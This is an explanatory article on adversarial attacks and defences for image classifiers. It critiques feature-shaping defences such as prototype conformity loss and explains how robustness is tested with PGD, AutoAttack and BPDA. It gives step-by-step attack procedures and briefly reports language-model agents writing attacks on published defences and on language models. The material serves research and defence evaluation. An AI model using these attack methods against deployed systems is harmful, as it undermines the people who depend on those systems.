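# Adversarial defence by shaping hidden features: class clustering, triplet losses and activation limits

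## Adversarial examples and the hidden features of a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person would barely notice, and an image classifier that had named the object correctly now gives another answer, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defences since.

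One family of defences works on the network's hidden features, the numbers it computes between the input and the answer. Some of these methods pull the features of each class into a tight cluster and push the clusters apart. Others compare distances between individual images' features during training, or limit the hidden units' outputs. Methods that shape only the features of unaltered images have mostly fallen to about zero accuracy under stronger attacks. Some of the same ideas still give a modest gain when added to training on attacked images.

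### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of a truck, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, has three colour values per pixel, so it enters the classifier as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a learned constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The output of the last hidden layer is the feature vector $f$, also called an embedding when distances between such vectors matter. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) uses a 110-layer network, trained on small colour photographs, whose feature vector has 1,024 entries.

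A final linear layer turns the features into one score per class. Class $j$ has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$, and its score, or logit, is $z_j = w_j^\top f + b_j$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$:

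$$L(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y^\top f + b_y)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top f + b_j)}$$

Suppose there are three classes, and the truck photograph gets logits of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for bird. Softmax gives truck a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If an attacker raises the car logit to 6 without changing the others, the probability of truck drops to 0.12, the loss rises to 2.1, and the predicted class becomes car.

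A handful of public image collections supply nearly all the experiments in this field:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, without colour.
- Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing in the same format as MNIST.
- SVHN: digits from house numbers in Google Street View, 32×32 in colour. MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 training and 26,032 test digits.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, which Krizhevsky and two colleagues collected and split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
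- CIFAR-100: the same format with 100 classes.
- Tiny ImageNet: 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs.
- ImageNet: full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

A robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 is worse than random guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time because the test set is balanced across ten classes.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier, so a test has to limit the change. The attacked image is $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the change. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of $\delta$. An adversarial example is an attacked image within this budget that the network misclassifies, although it classifies $x$ correctly. Most work on hidden features uses the ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately.

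The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. The main alternative is an ℓ2 limit, which restricts the total length of the change, commonly to 0.5 on pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a little over 2 steps, so Bunzel (2026) treats it as the weaker threat in *VanillaBench*.

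*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter, using a single linear unit. If the unit has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of the corresponding weight's sign, the unit's output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on the change to each input stays the same. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the output moves by about 96 times the average weight size. If the weights are all of one size, moving each input by ε in a random direction typically changes the output by less than 2 times that size, because the changes mostly cancel.

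The early experiments are consistent with this explanation. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0% with deliberately chosen changes to the images that had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The size of the budget has a large effect on any reported figure. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) includes an 18-layer network, trained to cope with a range of budgets, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as follows:

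| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.08% | 86.44% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |

A robust accuracy without its ε therefore says very little.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that the usual perturbation budgets have grown well past the point where a person would fail to notice the change. A small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives this argument some support. People correctly classified only about 90% of CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the study attributes the errors to images that no longer fit their original label. This suggests that the ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 100%.

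### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has a network's weights can use gradients much as training does, but hold the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step, adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

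One large step is a crude search, because the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
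4. Pull any value that has left the interval from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$ back to the nearer end. This is the projection. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, or the result is not an image.
5. Return to step 2, for a total of K steps.

The settings have become conventional. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still tests with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps, and uses 10 steps to generate examples for its standard training baselines. Four steps of 2/255 can reach the edge of the budget from the original image, so most of the steps are left for changing direction as the gradient changes. Attackers often repeat the process from several random starts and keep any successful example.

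PGD can prove that an adversarial example exists, but not that none exists. Its search depends on useful gradients, and a defence can degrade them without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean images and one-step adversarial examples equally, and kept regenerating the adversarial examples against the current network. The error rate on one-step adversarial examples from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

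Aleksander Madry and colleagues put PGD in place of the single step and wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing an image within the budget, given the weights θ. The outer minimum is over the weights, and it makes the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. No formula solves the inner problem, so each update approximates it with K steps of PGD. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, credit this method with the first classifier to show real robustness on CIFAR-10. In their tests, an undefended network scored 95.01% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under 20-step PGD, while an adversarially trained network scored 87.14% and 45.72%. The strength of the inner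 attack seems to matter a good deal. In a comparison by Mustafa and colleagues at the smaller budget of 0.02, an earlier scheme that also mixed fresh adversarial examples into training had 7.8% accuracy under PGD, while the network of Madry's group had 48.5%.

Johnson and Rim observe that adversarial training, unlike most proposed defences, has consistently withstood attacks designed against it, but is held back by the computation it requires. Every PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. This is manageable for a small network. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), full PGD training of an 18-layer network took 37 minutes on CIFAR-100 and 230 minutes on Tiny ImageNet. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*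 extrapolates from existing training methods and estimates that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Some variants reduce the computation by reusing gradients between updates, cutting the number of steps, or replacing the inner search with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes around each image.

Robust models also tend to have lower clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that a network classifies correctly. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. Against networks of the same or a closely related design, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a related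 design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changes.

Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two of the main explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the loss to features that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can overturn, so a network that learns to ignore them loses some accuracy. On either account, it matters which features a network learns, and defences on hidden layers try to shape those features.

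### What an attack does to the features

Mao and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of deer and plotted the resulting feature vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to a page so that close neighbours stay close. In the undefended network, the attacked deer split into well-separated groups, one for each wrong class the network assigned. A second plot showed trucks that the network mistook for birds after the attack, and their features lay in the middle of those of real birds. Adversarial training weakened this effect, separating some attacked trucks from the birds but leaving most among them.

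Some movement of this kind is inevitable because the last layer is linear, so the network can change its answer only if the feature vector crosses a boundary between two classes. More interestingly, the features of attacked images go well past the boundary and become hard to tell from those of genuine members of the wrong class. PGD would tend to produce this, since it keeps raising the loss after the answer has flipped. The plots are better evidence of which points are neighbours than of how far any point moved, because t-SNE distorts long distances.

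Mustafa and colleagues saw the same shift in networks with a two-dimensional feature layer, which they could plot. The accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 90.80% on clean images to 0.01% under PGD at ε = 0.03. They attribute the weakness to classes lying too close together in feature space, a result of training with cross-entropy loss, which in their view imposes no margin between classes.

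The formula supports their last point. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. It falls as the true class's lead grows, but it contains no term for the distance between the features of two images of the same class, and it sets no minimum gap between different classes. With ten classes and 1,024 features, at most nine directions in feature space affect the differences between logits. Along the other 1,015 or more, the features of a class can spread by any amount without changing the loss. It is less clear that this spread causes the network's vulnerability. A gap between classes protects an image only if the gap is wide compared with how far an attack within the budget can move the features, and a loss on clean images does not measure that distance.

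The most direct response is to add the missing terms to the loss. Mustafa and colleagues give each class a reference point in feature space, called a class centre or prototype, and train the network to place images close to their own centre and far from the others. Mao and colleagues compare images directly instead, using a triplet loss that trains the network to place an attacked image closer to a clean image of its own class than to one of another class. Other defences leave the arrangement of the classes alone and cap, prune or rescale the activations of hidden units, so that a small change at the input is less likely to grow as it passes through the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds this kind of defence to adversarial training, and reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack than rival add-on defences, with a modest loss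 of clean accuracy.

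## How a claimed defence is tested

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. An attack can fail because the image has no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size or because the search was too weak to find one, and robust accuracy does not distinguish between the two. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

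### Why attacks fail

Some attacks stop too early, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) retested a defence whose original evaluation used only 10 steps of PGD. With 100 steps, the defence's accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

Running an attack for more steps doesn't help much if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off early, at a lower value than an attack with a shrinking step size reached. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

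Attack software also has bugs. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if that image did not fool the network and an earlier one had. *AttackBench* (2024) scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result among all attacks tested. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library's version.

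### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail because the network masks its gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this. It may include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may change the input or the network at random, so that a single gradient is a poor guide to the average behaviour. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined, all accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

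Masking can arise without any such design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a remarkable degree of it in fully differentiable networks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Li and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of its robustness term.

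A reader should be suspicious of a claimed defence when attacks on it don't behave as expected. A white-box attack, which uses the network's weights and gradients, should do at least as well as a black-box attack, which sees only the outputs or works on a substitute network. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and a larger allowed change to the image should fool the network more often. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, since it could replace the image with one from another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a network that failed this last check, keeping 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could set every pixel to any value.

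The cross-entropy loss can mask gradients through rounding alone. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $z_i$ is its logit, and $y$ is the true class. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by 100. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-100}$, or $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, and $p_y$ falls short of 1 by about $3.3 \times 10^{-43}$. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about $1 - 6 \times 10^{-8}$. The computer therefore stores $p_y$ as exactly 1, and the first term disappears. The normal range of single precision ends near $10^{-38}$, so the other terms usually round to zero as well, either at once or when the computer multiplies them by small derivatives.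 PGD can cope with a tiny gradient because it uses only the sign, but the sign of zero is zero, and the image never moves.

Dividing all the logits by 100 makes the attack work again. The network's prediction doesn't change, but the true class now leads by 1 and $p_y$ is 0.23. The first coefficient becomes −0.77 and each of the other nine becomes 0.085. On one CIFAR-10 network with this problem, accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks.

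### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without tuning, so that its results would not depend on the skill or effort of the person testing the defence. It combines four attacks:

| Attack | What it optimises | Limit per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises the cross-entropy loss within the budget | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | Raises a chosen wrong class above the true class | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
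| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Searches at random for a change that fools the network, using only its output scores | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. The first step is twice the budget ε, and each update keeps part of the previous one's direction. In a run of 100 iterations, the attack checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous check left the step unchanged. After halving, it restarts from the best image so far. The large early steps explore the whole budget, and the smaller ones refine the best image found. Croce and Hein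 compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using cross-entropy throughout, and APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_w$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit overall. For logits of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.375. If the network multiplies all its logits by ten, the loss is (70 − 100)/(100 − 20), which is again −0.375. Cross-entropy, by contrast, falls from 0.049 to about $10^{-13}$, though the network's answer is the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect DLR either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead.

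AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims for one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

FAB instead looks for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify the image. It treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat, and uses the gradients of the logits to look for the nearest point across it. The attack succeeds if the change fits within the budget. Square Attack randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that bring the network closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't stop it.

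AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. In this invented example with ten images, × marks a wrong answer:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | | | | | | × | 90% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | × | × | × | | | | | | | × | 60% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | | × | × | × | × | | | | | × | 50% |
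| FAB, targeted | | | × | × | | × | | | | × | 60% |
| Square Attack | × | | | | | | × | | | × | 70% |
| All four | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | × | 20% |

The strongest single attack leaves five images correctly classified, but only images 8 and 9 are classified correctly under all four attacks. A real attacker needs only one adversarial example per image and can use whichever attack works, so the relevant accuracy is 20%.

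In practice, the attacks' results usually overlap much more. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry's group, the four attacks separately reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they reduced it to 44.04%. Combining attacks matters most when one of them fails. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on every network. Targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind, but FAB was as much as 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and APGD on cross-entropy 89.

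The main test of AutoAttack covered 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. For all but one, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, including the class-centre network of Mustafa and colleagues, and more than 30 points for eight of them. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had required PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The most robust models generally used some form of adversarial training, although the best one on MNIST was trained for provable guarantees.

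The lower figures under AutoAttack are strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, because AutoAttack used the same settings for every model. They are weaker evidence of how robust the models are, since a better attack could lower the figures again.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after every detail of that defence is fixed. The attacker may use everything known about the defence and is limited only by the threat model, for example its perturbation budget.

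A common obstacle is an operation with a useless gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 101, so a slight change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with the backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA:

1. Run the defence exactly as it is, including the rounding, and record the loss.
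2. Compute the gradient backwards through the classifier as usual.
3. At the rounding step, pretend that the output equals the input, so that the derivative is 1 instead of 0.
4. Use the resulting gradient to change the original image, and repeat.

If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, three steps of 2 take the pixel from 100 to 106, which rounds to 112, so the classifier receives a different value. The approximate gradient points in a useful direction on average, but it is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more iterations.

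Rounding is an easy case because its output is close to its input. For other operations, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles the real one. Thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defences, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in this encoding with ramps in the backward pass, and accuracy at ε = 0.031 dropped from 50% to 0%. Keeping the real operation in the forward pass is important, because the attack on this defence was many times less effective with the smooth version in both passes. For defences that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

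By 2020, most authors were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they studied from leading conferences, although nearly all had undergone such a test. Authors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Some had chosen a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even optimising it perfectly could produce an image that the network classified correctly.

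The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Several worked on the hidden features directly. In these, the attacker picks a real image of another class and changes the attacked image until its features at some inner layer match those of the real image. Tramèr and colleagues found this especially useful against defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues also found that many defences made adversarial training worse. A network that trains against a weak attack learns to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under their attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Researchers who add a defence to adversarial training therefore need to compare the result with adversarial training alone.

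### What AutoAttack misses, and how to check an attack

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is now standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the tool that RobustBench uses. But AutoAttack can't adapt to an unusual defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that adds random noise to the image and combines the predictions of several hidden layers. The network kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but about 11% under an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack replaced the combining rule with a simple average, found adversarial examples for that version, and applied them to the real defence. Attackers also make mistakes, and an earlier version of the same study had a bug that allowed changes ten times the budget.

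The DLR loss can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a classifier that could reject suspicious inputs and whose class scores were nearly equal for unfamiliar images. This made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small, and APGD with this loss left 20% accuracy, compared with 2% for APGD with cross-entropy. They propose six automatic checks for such failures, including whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped, and whether the attack succeeds with no limit on how much it can change the image. Attacks on six recent defences failed this last check on some of the ten images tested. This suggests that better attacks on these models may exist, though it doesn't show how much further they would lower accuracy.

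For ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, the remaining error in measured robustness seems to be small. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the classifier on the most additional images per step. They built one set for ℓ∞ budgets and one for ℓ2, using two older adversarially trained networks, and applied both sets unchanged to 45 top defences from RobustBench. The sets produced the lowest known accuracy for 29 of the defences, but mostly by hundredths of a percentage point.

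A more direct way to check an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep the defence's hidden layers and replace only the last layer. For each test image, they sample slightly changed versions, some well inside the budget and others at its edge. They then train a new last layer to separate the features of the two groups perfectly. This makes every version at the edge an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one. The attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. When an attack fails, the accuracy reported for the defence deserves little trust, though passing doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

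Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Results with language models have since weakened that claim. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents the papers and code of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. In the conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that researchers should test every new defence against this kind of automated search.

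## Prototype conformity loss: a region of hidden space for each class

The prototype conformity loss, which Mustafa and colleagues add to cross-entropy, pulls each image's features towards its own class's prototype and away from those of other classes. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained with this loss but without adversarial examples kept 27.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network. A publicly released version kept 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

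### The formula

For one image with feature vector $f$ and true class $y$, out of $k$ classes, the loss is

$$L_{PC} = \|f - c_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\Big)$$

where $c_j$ is the prototype of class $j$ and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Training minimises the sum of this quantity over the images.

- $\|f - c_y\|$ is the distance from the image's features to its own prototype. It makes each class compact, because the loss falls as the features move closer.
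- $\|f - c_j\|$ is the distance to another class's prototype. The formula subtracts its average, so the loss falls as the features move away from the other classes.
- $\|c_y - c_j\|$ is the distance between two prototypes. It doesn't depend on the image's features at all, and it drives the prototypes apart.

Prototype conformity loss was inspired by centre loss, which only pulls an image's features towards the centre of its own class. The prototypes in the newer loss are trainable parameters, like the network's weights, rather than averages computed from the training images.

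Take three classes with prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), and an image of the first class whose features are at (1, 0). The distance to its own prototype is 1. The distances to the other two are 3 and 3.16, and the distances from its own prototype to the others are 4 and 3. The loss is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 3.16 + 4 + 3) \approx -5.58$$

If the features move to their own prototype at (0, 0), the loss drops to −7, the lowest possible value for these prototypes. Moving a distance $d$ away from the prototype adds $d$ to the loss and can increase the average distance to the other prototypes by at most $d$.

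But the prototypes can move too. If the network multiplies all the coordinates by ten, the loss falls from −5.58 to −55.8. Multiplying them by a hundred lowers it to −558, and there is no lower limit. The cross-entropy loss used alongside it in training needn't prevent this growth, because the last layer's weights can shrink as the features grow, leaving the logits unchanged.

This kind of growth doesn't make the network more robust. Suppose the weights and biases of the layer that produces the features all grow tenfold. Each image's features are then ten times as far from the other classes, but an attack also moves them ten times as far, so the same adversarial examples still work.

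Mustafa and colleagues describe each class's region as a ball around its prototype that doesn't overlap the other balls, and they say an image belongs to a class only if it falls inside that class's region. But the formula contains no radius. Their classification rule picks the nearest prototype, so every point in the space belongs to some class, however far it is from every prototype. They found that an ordinary softmax layer performed equally well and used it in their tests.

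Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, the longer journal version of the work, square all the distances in the formula. This seems a small change, but it removes the pull towards the prototype. When the squares are expanded, the term $\|f\|^2$ appears once with a plus sign and once, on average, with a minus sign, and it cancels. The gradient with respect to the features becomes

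$$\frac{\partial L_{PC}}{\partial f} = 2\,(\bar{c} - c_y)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the other classes' prototypes. The features $f$ no longer appear in it. In the example, $\bar{c}$ is (2, 1.5), so the gradient is (4, 3) everywhere, and training pushes every image of the first class in the direction (−4, −3) with the same force. The squared loss is −25 when the features are on their own prototype and −50 when they are 5 units past it. As printed, then, the journal's formula separates the classes but doesn't make them compact. The authors' plots do show compact clusters, so cross-entropy may be doing some of this work, or the code may weight the terms differently.

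### Prototypes at several depths

Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several layers, so that the classes begin to separate before the last hidden layer. Their CIFAR-10 network has 110 layers, most of them in three stages of twelve blocks each. After the second stage, an auxiliary branch averages each of the 128 feature maps over the whole image and passes the averages through an extra layer with 512 outputs. After the third stage, the loss uses the averages of the 256 feature maps directly. It also uses the 1,024 features that the last hidden layer passes to the classifier. Each of these three places has its own ten prototypes, which together add 17,920 trainable parameters.

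Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images (50 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). The code repository of Mustafa and colleagues explains that this warm-up speeds up the formation of clusters.
2. Train for another 300 epochs on the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype losses at all three depths, updating the network's weights and the prototypes together.
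3. In the adversarial versions, also attack the training images during the second phase, using the gradient of the joint loss, and train on clean and attacked images together. The attack is either the single-step fast gradient sign method or PGD, with a budget drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05.

The conference paper's equations add a cross-entropy term at every auxiliary branch, but its training algorithm and architecture description include cross-entropy only at the final layer. The journal version introduces a weight τ on the prototype losses and reports a training time of 102.9 seconds per epoch, compared with 25.9 for cross-entropy alone.

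### Two propositions about robustness

The theoretical argument for the loss concerns all the feature vectors that an attacker can produce from one image. If $F(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, this set is

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{F(x + \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

Mustafa and colleagues call it the adversarial polytope, although they note that it need not be convex. They state two propositions about it:

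- Reducing the overlap between an image's polytope and the polytopes of images from other classes lowers the attacker's success rate.
- Let λ be the largest distance from the centre of a polytope to its outer boundary. If the two closest images of different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, the classifier is guaranteed to be robust within the budget ε.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the two closest images are 3 apart. An attacker can move each image's features by at most 1, so a gap of at least 1 remains between the two sets. A decision boundary through the gap classifies both images correctly whatever the attacker does.

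The guarantee holds only if the sets are separated and the trained classifier puts its boundary in the gap between them. A softmax layer could put the boundary elsewhere, and an attack could then cross it without coming near the features of any other image. A margin measured on training images also may not hold for new ones.

The more serious problem is λ, because nothing in the loss measures or limits how far an attack moves the features. The loss contains distances between features and prototypes, so it can increase the distance of 3 in the example. But multiplying the features by ten makes the distance 30 and λ 10, which is no improvement. The network could even become less robust, because one way to separate classes is to amplify small differences between images, and this can also amplify the attacker's changes.

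Neither version of the paper reports λ for any network, but in the journal version, the caption to a plot of prototypes moving apart describes the outcome as "a guaranteed robustness against adversarial attacks". The paper's second proposition supports this only if λ grows more slowly than the distances between classes. Adversarial training does discourage a large λ to some extent, because the loss then includes features that an attack has moved, but only for the attacks used in training.

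### Results under the authors' attacks

Most of the CIFAR-10 tests use a budget of ε = 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255. The PGD attack takes 10 steps of size ε/10. The black-box test runs the defended network on adversarial examples generated on VGG-19, which has a different design.

| Training | Clean | Single step | PGD | PGD from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
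| With prototype loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
| With prototype loss and single-step adversarial examples | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% | 84.5% |
| With prototype loss and PGD adversarial examples | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

In these figures, the prototype loss barely lowers clean accuracy, and adding adversarial training raises it, which is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy by several points. On CIFAR-100, PGD training has the usual effect. Clean accuracy falls from 71.90% to 68.32%, while accuracy under PGD attack rises from 25.9% to 36.1%.

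Adversarial training with the method of Madry's group scored 48.5% under PGD at the smaller budget of 0.02. The prototype loss alone scored 39.3%, which was weaker even under the authors' own attack. Combining the loss with adversarial training scored 58.5%, 10 points higher than adversarial training alone.

The results on MNIST are less favourable. The conference paper's comparison leaves out Madry's method, but the journal version includes it. Under PGD at ε = 0.15, Madry's method has 93.7% accuracy and the best prototype network has 80.2%. At the standard MNIST budget of 0.3, the prototype network with PGD training has only 39.8% accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 88.50% for the Madry group's MNIST network at the same budget under the much stronger AutoAttack.

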